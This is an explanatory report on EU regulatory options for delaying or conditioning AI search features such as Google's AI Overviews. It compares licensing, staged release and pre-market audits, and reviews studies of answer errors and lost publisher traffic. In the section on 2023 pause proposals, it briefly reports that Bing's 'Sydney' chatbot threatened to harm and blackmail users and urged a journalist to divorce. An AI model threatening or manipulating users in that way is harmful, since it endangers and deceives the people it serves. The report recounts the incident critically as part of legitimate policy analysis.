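# Pausing or Staging the Rollout of Generative AI in Search: Regulatory Options and the EU's Capacity to Act Quickly

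## What is AI search, and which EU laws apply to it?

AI search services answer queries with text that an AI model writes from web results. Some are built into search engines, such as Copilot in Microsoft's Bing and AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search, while others are part of a chatbot, such as ChatGPT search. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the user to read through, whereas AI search gives a written answer, usually with a few links.

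That changes who selects what people read. In *Generative AI* (2026), the French telecoms regulator Arcep calls these services a new gateway to the internet, comparable to internet providers and search engines. It is concerned that people who get a single answer in ordinary language have less reason to open the original pages. A mistake or slant in that answer can reach a very large audience soon after launch, so some people want governments to be able to delay a launch or attach conditions to it. The European Union has no law specifically for AI search, but five older or broader laws apply to parts of it. What an authority can do under them depends a good deal on which part it wants to stop.

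### How an AI answer is made

*Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, Negreiro's briefing for the European Parliament, describes AI search as combining a large language model, which has learned to produce language from huge amounts of text, with a system that retrieves documents. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation.

Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a query about a lawn full of weeds. The model first generates several related searches, on the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. Google calls this step query fan-out. Google's ordinary ranking systems run these searches against its web index and return pages. The model then writes an answer using the information in those pages, and the user sees it with links to pages that support it.

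Google filters AI search answers at several points, starting with whether to show a written answer at all. It designed AI Overviews to avoid highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, according to *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), and they may not appear for breaking news or for unusual queries on which the web has little good material. Spam filters remove some pages before the model can use them. Other filters block harmful or explicit text, and Google applies stricter standards to the supporting sources for questions about subjects such as health and money. When AI Mode's systems have low confidence in an answer, the user generally gets a list of links instead. Google sets all these thresholds itself, and it expected AI Mode to answer more questions over time.

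Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Google wrote in the same document that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate", or invent facts, in the way other language-model products might. It conceded that AI Mode may in rare cases confidently state something false, misread a page or miss the context. Google published no error rates there for either product, so outsiders cannot tell how often these errors occur. Answers also change with the wording of a question. Google gives the example of asking why an iguana is a good pet and asking why it isn't.

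The links let users check the answer to some extent. Arcep found that AI services generally show a limited number of sources per answer, and that how they choose those sources remains largely opaque.

AI search answers are awkward to regulate because they do not exist until somebody asks for them. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, contrasts them with ordinary platform posts, which exist independently and which the platform can take down. A provider has to prevent or redirect a generated answer as it is created. An order to delete one bad answer therefore achieves little, since the same question may produce a similar one later. An authority that wants a lasting effect has to target the system that produces the answers.

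### Launches and use

The main launches came within three years.

- February 2023: Microsoft opened a preview of the "new Bing", which put a chatbot running on an OpenAI model into its search engine. It later renamed the chatbot Copilot.
- May 2023: Google began testing written answers in Search with volunteers in the United States.
- May 2024: Google launched AI Overviews for the general public in the United States; most EU countries got them later.
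- October 2024: OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, at first for paying users.
- March 2025: Google began testing AI Mode, a conversational form of search.
- May 2025: Google launched AI Mode across the United States.
- October 2025: Google expanded AI Mode globally.

AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users worldwide by May 2026, and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, according to Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. The best data series for the EU covers ChatGPT search. OpenAI had reported 11.2 million monthly users there as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, more than sixteen times the October 2024 figure.

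Comparisons with older search engines need care because their user totals include people who never look at a written answer. PPC Land, in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), gives 364 million monthly EU users for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. All these figures come from the companies. In late 2025, Çetin and colleagues considered the public data insufficient to show that AI search had replaced the ranked list of results.

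People also type longer queries into AI search. Pichai said in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones (Kanchwala, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*). Longer queries often contain more information about the person asking, which makes data protection law relevant.

### The model, the feature and the service

An authority that wants to hold back AI search can act on the model, the feature or the service. The model is the trained program that writes the text, such as a version of Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT. The feature is a function that a company builds around a model for a particular purpose, such as AI Overviews, with its own rules for when it appears and what it omits. The service is the website or app people visit, such as Google Search, Bing or ChatGPT.

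Google's AI Overviews are fairly easy to separate from the rest of its search engine. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* relays an explanation that retrieval and ranking work as before, and AI Overviews are added on top using their own AI. If that is right, Google could switch off the summaries for one country or one subject and still show the links. This is the narrowest of the interventions and probably the easiest to defend as proportionate.

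An order against a model would affect far more than search. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. According to Pichai, more than 8.5 million developers were building with Google's models each month by May 2026. They do not all use the same model, but blocking a widely used one over its search answers would also disrupt translation tools, office software and other products. Blocking a whole search service would be imprecise in a different way, because users would lose the ordinary results along with the AI-written ones.

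When Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot, it ran the feature and the service, while OpenAI supplied the model. An authority would therefore have had to write to OpenAI about training data and to Microsoft about search results. Bing also uses models in ways that users don't see. Çetin and colleagues report that Microsoft used GPT-4 to generate descriptions of web pages, and a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to predict clicks and judge the quality of content. A ban on AI-written answers would not affect those uses.

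The boundaries are getting harder to draw, though. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience by July 2026. In ChatGPT, a conversation can switch between answers based on training alone and answers based on a web search. An order to suspend "the search feature" would have to specify which of those answers it covered.

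### Pause, staged release, conditional release and withdrawal

A pause is a temporary stop, before or after launch, that ends on a set date or once the company has resolved a stated problem. A staged release expands in steps, by users, countries, topics or functions, with a check before each step. A conditional release is allowed only while the company meets set requirements, such as showing its sources, withholding AI-written answers to medical questions or passing an independent audit. Withdrawal takes a product away from people who already have it, with no promise of return.

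A company can choose to do any of these, or an authority with the right power can order it. Google, for example, chose to release AI Mode in stages. After internal evaluations and tests with trusted testers, it first offered AI Mode in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment, starting with subscribers to one of its paid plans. In *Google AI Mode’s Query Fan-Out Technique*, Solis counts about three months in test mode before the general US launch. Google designed the steps, ran the checks and decided when it had passed them. A regulator that imposed a staged release would want at least to decide when the company had passed the checks, and perhaps to run them itself.

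The four can apply to different layers at once. An authority might let a model stay on the market but pause one feature that uses it, and take no action against the service as a whole. A withdrawal may disrupt the habits of millions of people and the businesses built around those habits, whereas a pause before launch takes away nothing that people already rely on.

### Five laws and their enforcers

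The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's control over their personal data, including data in a model's training text and in the questions they type. National data protection authorities enforce it, mostly after a company has begun to process data. Cross-border cases normally go to the lead authority, which is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects users and society against illegal content and large-scale risks to elections, minors, health and fundamental rights. The European Commission supervises the largest services in cooperation with national authorities, mainly after launch. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights against harm from AI systems and models. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems, while national authorities supervise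 most other systems. The Act works mainly before launch, because most duties begin when a company first makes a model or system available in the EU, which the Act calls "placing on the market". Competition law protects rivals and customers against anticompetitive agreements and abuse by dominant companies. The Commission and national competition authorities enforce it, nearly always after the conduct has started. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) keeps markets open to those who compete with or depend on "gatekeepers", the very large platform companies that the Commission has designated. The Commission enforces it chiefly against services already running, though its rules bind a gatekeeper from the first day of a launch and require no proof of harm.

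None of the five laws normally requires a search engine to get an authority's approval before it launches AI-written answers. An EU authority that wants to delay a launch has to find a breach, or a serious enough risk of one, of a law written for another purpose.

The laws also apply to different layers. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the model's provider. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services, which for search means very large online search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly EU users that the Commission has designated. Google Search and Bing have that status, and so, since August 2026, does ChatGPT, which the Commission considers a "hybrid service", according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads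 the decision as covering ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its conversational one. That distinction may be hard to maintain, since PPC Land notes that the Commission can also investigate the functions behind a designated service and any related system. The GDPR applies to personal data in all three layers. Competition law and the DMA apply to a company's conduct in a market, and a company can be covered by one law but not another. Google is a gatekeeper under the DMA, for example, but OpenAI was not one when ChatGPT was designated under the DSA.

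### Product safety and the supervision of a running service

The AI Act and the DSA differ because they draw on two older ideas of regulation. The AI Act draws on product-safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy checks it against set requirements, documents the result and puts it on sale. An authority that later finds a fault can order a repair or a recall. The DSA supervises services, much as regulators oversee banks. The business keeps operating while it repeatedly assesses its own risks, submits to audits and answers the supervisor's questions, and the supervisor presses for changes as problems appear.

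AI search fits both ideas imperfectly. A model has a version number and a release date, so someone can examine it before the public gets it. But an answer also depends on the index, the filters and what is on the web that day, and companies replace the model at short notice. Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025 with a custom version of Gemini 2.0. Solis reports that by the US launch in May, both AI Mode and AI Overviews were moving to Gemini 2.5. An audit finished in April would have described a product that was about to change.

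Çetin and colleagues argue that AI search falls between the two laws. They say the AI Act concentrates on safety before deployment, while the DSA concentrates on continuing oversight of user-generated content. In their view, similar services therefore face different rules depending on whether the AI is built into a search engine, partly integrated with other products or offered on its own. Since they published in December 2025, ChatGPT's designation has narrowed the gap for the most prominent stand-alone service, but a smaller chatbot with a search function is still outside the DSA's top tier.

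Their division is also a little too neat. Some AI Act duties continue after a model is on the market, and one DSA duty applies before a launch. A designated service must make an ad hoc risk assessment before it deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The company carries out that assessment itself, and the duty does not require it to wait for the Commission's consent.

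## What tools can delay or limit a launch?

A company that only has to assess its own risks can launch as soon as it finishes the assessment. To delay the launch further, a rule must require the company to wait for something else, such as a set date, a regulator's decision, an auditor's report or good results from a smaller launch. Legislators can choose from about seven kinds of rule, which differ in what triggers them, who has to prove what, what happens if the regulator does not respond, and what ends the restriction.

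### Seven tools, from strictest to mildest

| Tool | Trigger | Who must prove what | If the regulator stays silent | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | A law or order covering a whole class of products | The government justifies the ban; no company can earn an exemption with its own evidence | The ban continues | A set date or a new law |
| Licence or approval | A company wants to launch | The company shows that the product is safe enough | No launch | Approval, often with conditions |
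| Notification with a waiting period | A company plans a launch | The company supplies information; the regulator must find grounds to object | The launch goes ahead when the period ends | The end of the period, or early clearance |
| Compulsory pre-market audit | A planned launch or a major change | The company satisfies an independent auditor | The launch goes ahead after the audit, unless the law also requires consent | A completed audit, or a pass if the law requires one |
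| Staged release with thresholds | The next step up in users, countries, topics or functions | The company shows that the last step stayed within agreed limits | The law must choose: the product stays at its current size or moves up | Passing the last check |
| Limits on topics or users | A risk in one subject or to one group | The regulator shows the risk; the company shows that its filters work | The limit stays and the rest of the product runs | New evidence or a review date |
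| Order after launch | Evidence of harm or of a breach | The regulator proves its case | The product stays available | A repair, an expiry date or a court ruling |

These are typical forms, and real laws mix them. The ranking reflects how much a company must clear before launch, which is a poor guide to how severely a tool can affect the company. An order after launch ranks last, but it can remove a product that millions of people use, while a waiting period may delay a launch by only a few weeks.

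Most proposals for regulating AI borrow the idea of licensing, usually from medicine. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may continue. The regulator needs the tests to make an informed decision, and without the veto a company could ignore the results. Long before any decision, the combination leads a company to test more, because it expects the regulator to set a higher bar than it would set for itself. The paper finds that most of the cost of approval comes from the tests, not the decision.

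The event that triggers a review is harder to define for AI search than for a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act when a company wants to market a drug. According to the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), a memo from a group of experts, requiring approval at the point of sale may be preferable for AI, since rules on marketing raise free-speech problems in the United States. But people use AI Overviews without paying, so that requirement would not cover them. A rule for AI search would more likely apply when a feature opens to the public or reaches a certain number of users. It would also have to specify whether putting a new model behind an existing feature counts as a new launch.

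If the regulator doesn't respond, a company that needs a licence cannot launch, but one that only has to give notice can launch when the waiting period ends. An understaffed licensing office therefore blocks every launch, which at least gives companies a reason to send it good evidence early. Under a notification scheme, the same office lets every launch through, so the length of the waiting period matters a great deal, as does whether the regulator may pause it when a company answers a question poorly.

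Staged release is the tool most like a drug trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes a version in which a company would first give a model to a small group, such as vetted researchers, instead of running its first real test on the whole population. Drug trials typically grow from fewer than 100 people to several hundred and then to as many as 3,000. One per cent of Google Search's 364 million monthly EU users is 3.6 million people, more than a thousand times the largest of those trials. A stage of that size would reveal errors too rare for a laboratory test to find, but it would also expose many people to them, so the first stages would probably have to be far smaller.

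Conditions that apply only after release are hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The first of these proposals was a response to AI search. About a week after Microsoft opened its new Bing in February 2023, the chatbot, which Microsoft's staff called Sydney, was generating threats to harm and blackmail users. In a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, it produced messages declaring love for him and urging him to divorce. Similar incidents had occurred months before the public launch.

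Later that month, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and AI entrepreneur, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, published *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* They wanted governments to allow controlled research but pause large-scale deployment, such as the release of an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. Their precedents were drug trials, which expand only as evidence accumulates, and the ethics boards that review publicly funded research on humans.

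The pause was to last until an effective framework for AI safety existed, but Marcus and Rempel Garner set no date and no test for when the framework would be good enough. A company therefore could not have shortened the pause by improving its product, and a deadlocked legislature could have prolonged it for years. No government adopted the idea. Microsoft kept its chatbot running, and Google began testing written answers in the United States three months later. Marcus brought part of the proposal to Congress, where, as Carpenter and Ezell report, he called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to evaluate large-scale deployment.

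In the better-known pause letter of 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against threats to human existence, instead asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts were to agree on safety protocols that outsiders would audit. More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, including Marcus, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, according to Communications of the ACM's *Rage Against the Intelligent Machines*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet did not sign it.

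The letter asked for a pause in training, so it would have left Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT in service. Critics faulted it for hype, for its sponsor's reliance on Musk's money and for listing people who had not signed, as Casey Newton recounts in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. Newton still supported the pause as a small request given the pace of change, but the laboratories went on training. The call for outside audits kept its support for longer, partly because opponents of the pause shared it. Casovan and Shankar, in *Generative AI Needs Guardrails, Not a Pause*, rejected a halt but endorsed independent audits and certification.

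One day after the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend deployment of OpenAI's GPT products. The request relied on existing consumer law, a tool listed at the bottom of the table. It needed no new statute, but the regulator would have to find a breach.

Around the turn of 2024, Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, sent US competition officials and members of Congress his *Letter to Regulators and Lawmakers on Antitrust Concerns* because Google was about to add its new Gemini model to its search engine. He feared that written answers would take the value of other people's websites and leave users little reason to visit them. When Public Citizen tried some queries, Google's Bard chatbot explained black holes without any links, and Bing produced a table of volcanic activity almost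 identical to one on the first site it cited.

Weissman asked for an investigation and for guidelines with two prohibitions. The first would bar dominant search engines from giving rich narrative answers drawn from the web. At a minimum, the guidelines would bar every AI search service from giving an answer that in effect copied a single source. These are permanent limits on design rather than delays. The first prohibition would apply even to a perfectly accurate answer with links, so Google could not have met it by passing a safety test. The officials did not stop the launch, and Google opened AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024.

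The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, developed the licensing idea in the most detail, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It proposed one approval gate for foundation models, its term for roughly what EU law calls general-purpose AI models, and another for high-risk uses. Third parties would audit models before approval, and the developer would carry the burden of proof. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no such general gate. In May 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett returned to the comparison with drug approval, speaking of releasing models once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that followed in June expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive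 Order*, though critics say it amounts to licensing in practice.

### How far does the drug analogy hold?

A drug developer must state what the drug is for, and the FDA judges it for that purpose. AI search, by contrast, takes questions on any subject, including chest pain, elections and lawnmowers. The AI Now Institute's experts thought approval worked best for a model put to a particular use and much less well for a general model, because nobody can list all of a general model's possible harms in advance. AI search falls between the two, since it is an application but nearly as general as the model underneath. A regulator could narrow the problem by approving written answers one subject at a time and allowing only plain links for subjects not yet approved.

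Before a drug trial starts, the developer and the FDA agree on its endpoints, the results the trial has to show. For a heart stent, an endpoint might be a given reduction in major cardiac events. They can do this because regulators know roughly what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has established measurements and known probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell find nothing comparable for the most advanced AI models, whose worst harms may be ones nobody has imagined.

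Their main concern is catastrophic risk, but much of what can go wrong in search is more ordinary. A trial could count how often answers about medicine doses are wrong, or how often the linked pages fail to support the answer. It would have trouble detecting a slow loss of visitors to news sites, or a slant that matters only in an election year. Drug trials have a similar gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA concentrates on risks to life from using a product and covers discrimination and other systemic risks less well. Auditors may also have trouble measuring even the errors that can be counted.

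Approval also depends on the product staying the same. A drug keeps the same chemistry after approval, whereas companies replace the model behind AI search at short notice. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical software through a "predetermined change control plan", in which the developer sets out in advance which changes it may make without new approval. A new use still needs a new application. A plan for AI search might allow daily updates to the web index but require a retest whenever the company replaced the model. Small changes can still add up to a large one. The FDA has a quicker route for devices that resemble ones it has already approved, and reviews of that route have found that successive generations drifted away from the use the agency first approved.

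Showing benefit may be the hardest part. The FDA can approve a drug with severe side effects if it does enough good, but the AI Now Institute's experts saw no agreement on what would count as effectiveness for AI. Usage and revenue figures do not show that the public is better off. Search has the advantage that an obvious comparison already exists. A regulator could require a trial in which some users get written answers and others get only links, then compare how many in each group find the right information and how quickly.

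Doctors can decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, which also protects the public when the drug regulator has been lax. Google's search users have no comparable intermediary. On the other hand, Carpenter and Ezell worry about small laboratories releasing models without the regulator noticing, which is much less of a problem with a search feature that millions of people can see.

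So the analogy fits a search feature in a limited set of subjects better than it fits a model. The FDA also gained the powers that people now want to copy gradually. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect and remove drugs only once they were on the market. In 1937 an untested solvent in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required review before sale. It did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell conclude from this history that lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, can help regulators learn what to test for. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise suggested starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency. The drawback is that people may get hurt while the regulator learns.

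### Arguments over approval before launch

The main argument for requiring approval before launch is that it gives the regulator leverage. A company that cannot launch without consent has a strong reason to produce evidence. The AI Now Institute's experts considered this the point at which a regulator is potentially most powerful, and they saw a marked drop in the FDA's ability to act once a product was in commercial use. A delay can also give institutions time to prepare. Platformer describes a proposal by Aviv Ovadya, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, to bring in people from fields such as education and journalism before a launch. They would work out how a model might affect their institutions and build defences, which he calls "violet teaming".

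Approval also costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that a multi-stage clinical trial costs tens of millions of dollars and warns that a similar burden in AI could benefit the companies that already dominate. It proposes lighter requirements for small companies with few users. This should work reasonably well in search, where the main worry is a mistake that reaches a very large audience. A threshold based on users would spare a newcomer the cost until it had grown, but it would then face a large bill just as it began to compete seriously with Google.

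It is less clear whether regulators can do the job. Even Marcus and Rempel Garner conceded that most governments lack the agility and knowledge to keep pace with AI. A regulator that relies on industry for expertise may end up serving industry. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and the agency regularly waived the rule that should have excluded them. The institute wants compulsory fees from AI companies to pay for independent staff and outside experts. But the AI Now Institute's experts warned that fees also make a regulator dependent on industry, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay them. Some funding from general taxation would reduce that risk, but neither source of funding would produce experienced examiners quickly.

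A government that licenses systems that write text can end up licensing speech. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions about what its model may output. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept that US courts may treat licensing of AI models as a restraint on speech, but think a licensing scheme could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. They consider an outright moratorium legally riskier.

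The fourth safeguard fits badly with the drug model, in which the developer has to prove its case and the regulator can refuse approval simply because it remains unconvinced. A legislator might divide the burden by requiring the company to supply the test results and the regulator to explain why they are not good enough. American constitutional law does not bind the EU, but the danger of political pressure is at least as great for a search engine as for other AI products, because people use it to read about their own government. Testing whether the linked pages support an answer would be safer than testing whether the answer is politically balanced.

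Restrictions may also push activity elsewhere. Casovan and Shankar expected that a pause would drive research into secrecy, let bad actors carry on and delay useful work such as drug discovery. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could give Chinese rivals an advantage. These concerns apply more to halting research than to holding back a feature, since Google could keep developing AI Mode while Europeans waited for it. Places with looser rules also sometimes adopt stricter ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States and then moved towards the American standard.

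Users can move much faster than laboratories, though. Somebody who finds no AI-generated answer on Google can ask a chatbot instead, so restricting one company may mainly send its users to a competitor that has passed no test. A rule would have to cover rival services of similar size, including chatbots, at the same time.

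## Could an audit before launch find the harms that matter?

A pre-market audit protects the public only from faults that an auditor can find before launch. Tests of AI search services already in use give a fair idea of which faults a few thousand test questions would reveal and which they would miss.

### Errors in news, election and health answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. In 18 countries, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, and found at least one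 significant problem in 45%. In 31%, the sources were missing, were wrong or did not support the text, and 20% contained inaccuracies serious enough to mislead a reader.

These averages depend a lot on the product and the question. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant reached 25%. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same products would have scored better on a test with more questions about sport and fewer about trade policy. They were also improving, as the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51% in its first round to 37% in this one.

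The EBU and BBC left out AI Overviews because Google often showed none for these questions. An older test by two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023), did cover a search engine. From August to October 2023, they asked Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and in the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of the answers contained factual errors. AlgorithmWatch reports that Bing Chat put one Bavarian party at 4% in the polls on a day when forecasts ranged from 12% to 17%. The models have changed too much since then for the error rate to mean anything today, but the grading method is still worth copying. AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections* describes how experts from each place graded the answers, and a grader from elsewhere might well have accepted the 4%.

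AI Overviews now do fairly well on short factual questions. The AI company Oumi tested them for The New York Times with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. Across 4,326 searches, they were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* applied the 9% error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an Overview and that ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

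Google's AI Overviews seem to be worse on health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by physicians (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of them. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, and most of the points they lost on accuracy and completeness were for leaving things out. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians had named a false or dangerous claim in advance, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, and 22.2% of these Overviews contained such a claim. But when questions called for emergency care, 94.9% of Overviews sent the user to it with suitable urgency.

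There are reasons to discount these figures a little. The questions had a median length of 31 words, longer than a typical search, and the physicians wrote their marking schemes for chatbots that give longer answers. Agnoli and colleagues found the cited pages slightly worse than Google's top five results on four of six measures of quality. But they did not grade what a reader would have learned from those results, so they could not tell whether Overviews leave people worse informed than plain links did.

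An auditor would have to test an Overview's accuracy separately from its links. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how accurate or complete it was. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with them. This may be because the model writes largely from its training and the system attaches links afterwards. Checking links is still useful, because users need them to verify what they read.

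### Lost visits and harms that need many users

People who get a written answer visit fewer websites. The best evidence is a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not, a drop of 38%. Agarwal and Sen have since put the drop at 39.8%. People who saw Overviews did not report finding information more easily.

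*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found a similar pattern. Users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in just 1% of visits to pages that had one. Unlike the experiment, this comparison cannot establish whether Overviews caused the difference, because Google shows them for different kinds of question.

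The effect on any one website is harder to estimate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but reached the EU only in 2025, so the German and French articles showed roughly what would have happened without Overviews. Search engine visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or about 100 million a month. An earlier estimate from the same research was about 15%, which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) still cite in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

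Even 5% probably understates the loss on searches that showed an Overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers come from the United States. Some publishers report far larger losses. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in 2024, soon after the launch. It also reports a 55% fall in search traffic at Business Insider, but that fall is measured from April 2022, two years before AI Overviews existed, so Overviews can't be the whole cause. Publishers have complained to competition authorities.

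Agarwal and Sen needed only about a thousand people to measure the loss of clicks, so a company could do the same before a general launch. But a small experiment can't show what publishers do next. If they lose enough income from the drop in search traffic, they may cut staff or close, and AI search then has less good material to draw on. A newspaper that closes probably won't reopen after Google changes its design. This sort of problem fits the general account of systemic risk in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), in which the harm is large, the damage to a group or institution exceeds the sum of the damage to individuals, the harm may be irreversible, and failures spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict.

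The harm from election errors depends on scale in another way. If a service gives one voter the wrong polling day, that voter has a problem, but if a large share of voters get the same answer on the same morning, the result of the election may be in doubt. An auditor could find the error in a laboratory, but the audit cannot show how far it would spread before someone corrected it.

### Designing the audit

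An auditor of AI Overviews would first have to specify the version of the feature, the model it runs on and the countries to test. The auditor also has to define which errors count before seeing any answers, or the auditor and the company will argue over which bad results count. A "grave error" might be an answer that could lead to death or serious injury if someone followed it, or that could stop someone from voting. Outside evaluations of models under the AI Act's code of practice can't replace a test of the search feature, because a model can behave differently once a company adds a search index and filters.

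The choice of questions affects the result more than anything else. Even the share of searches that produce an Overview varies widely with the questions used. Xu and colleagues found Overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Agarwal and Sen's volunteers got them on about 42% of their searches, and nearly all of HealthBench's questions produced one. A fair estimate of the overall error rate needs a random sample of real searches, which only the company has, so it would have to supply them with personal details removed. The auditor would then add questions on health, elections, money and other subjects where a mistake can do serious damage. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) offers a model for one such subject, with 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care.

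An unlaunched product has no usage records, and past searches are an imperfect substitute because people write longer queries once they know that an AI will answer. So the audit's sample would also have to include some conversational questions.

The EU has 24 official languages, and an average over all of them could hide a serious weakness in the smaller ones. An auditor should report each language separately and use graders who live where people speak it. This multiplies the work, so it would be cheaper to approve the feature only in languages the auditor has tested and let the company pay for more tests when it wants to add languages.

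Human grading is slow. In the EBU and BBC study, 271 journalists graded about 11 answers each. Agnoli and colleagues instead used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to apply physicians' marking schemes, after confirming on 3,000 examples that it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. But AI graders also make mistakes, and a bigger sample does not remove them. To check whether links supported 12,175 statements, the same researchers ran an automatic classifier, which marked 47.1% as supported. When people checked 100 of the statements, they found the classifier was too strict, and the corrected estimate was 56.7%. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 45.3% to 68.6%, almost entirely because people had checked so few statements. With perfect grading, the margin would have been less than one percentage point either way. Auditors who use an AI grader should therefore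 spend much of their budget on human checks.

The marking scheme also needs to be specific, because a grader asked only whether an answer looks correct will miss errors that a specialist knows to look for. In the health study, 93.4% of the Overviews passed a general test for factual errors. But among those that passed and for which physicians had named a dangerous claim to look for, 28% contained it.

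Access is a bigger obstacle before launch than after it. Outsiders now test Google by imitating ordinary users. Xu and colleagues' program typed each query letter by letter with random pauses, from a data centre in Virginia, and their findings cover only the American version. Oumi used software that hides the signs of automation, but still could not tell which text Google had given to Gemini. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch saw several Overviews name Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, months after he had left office. Political Overviews later became rarer, and AlgorithmWatch could not find out why (*Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*). None of these methods works on an unreleased product, so the auditor would depend on the company for a test version.

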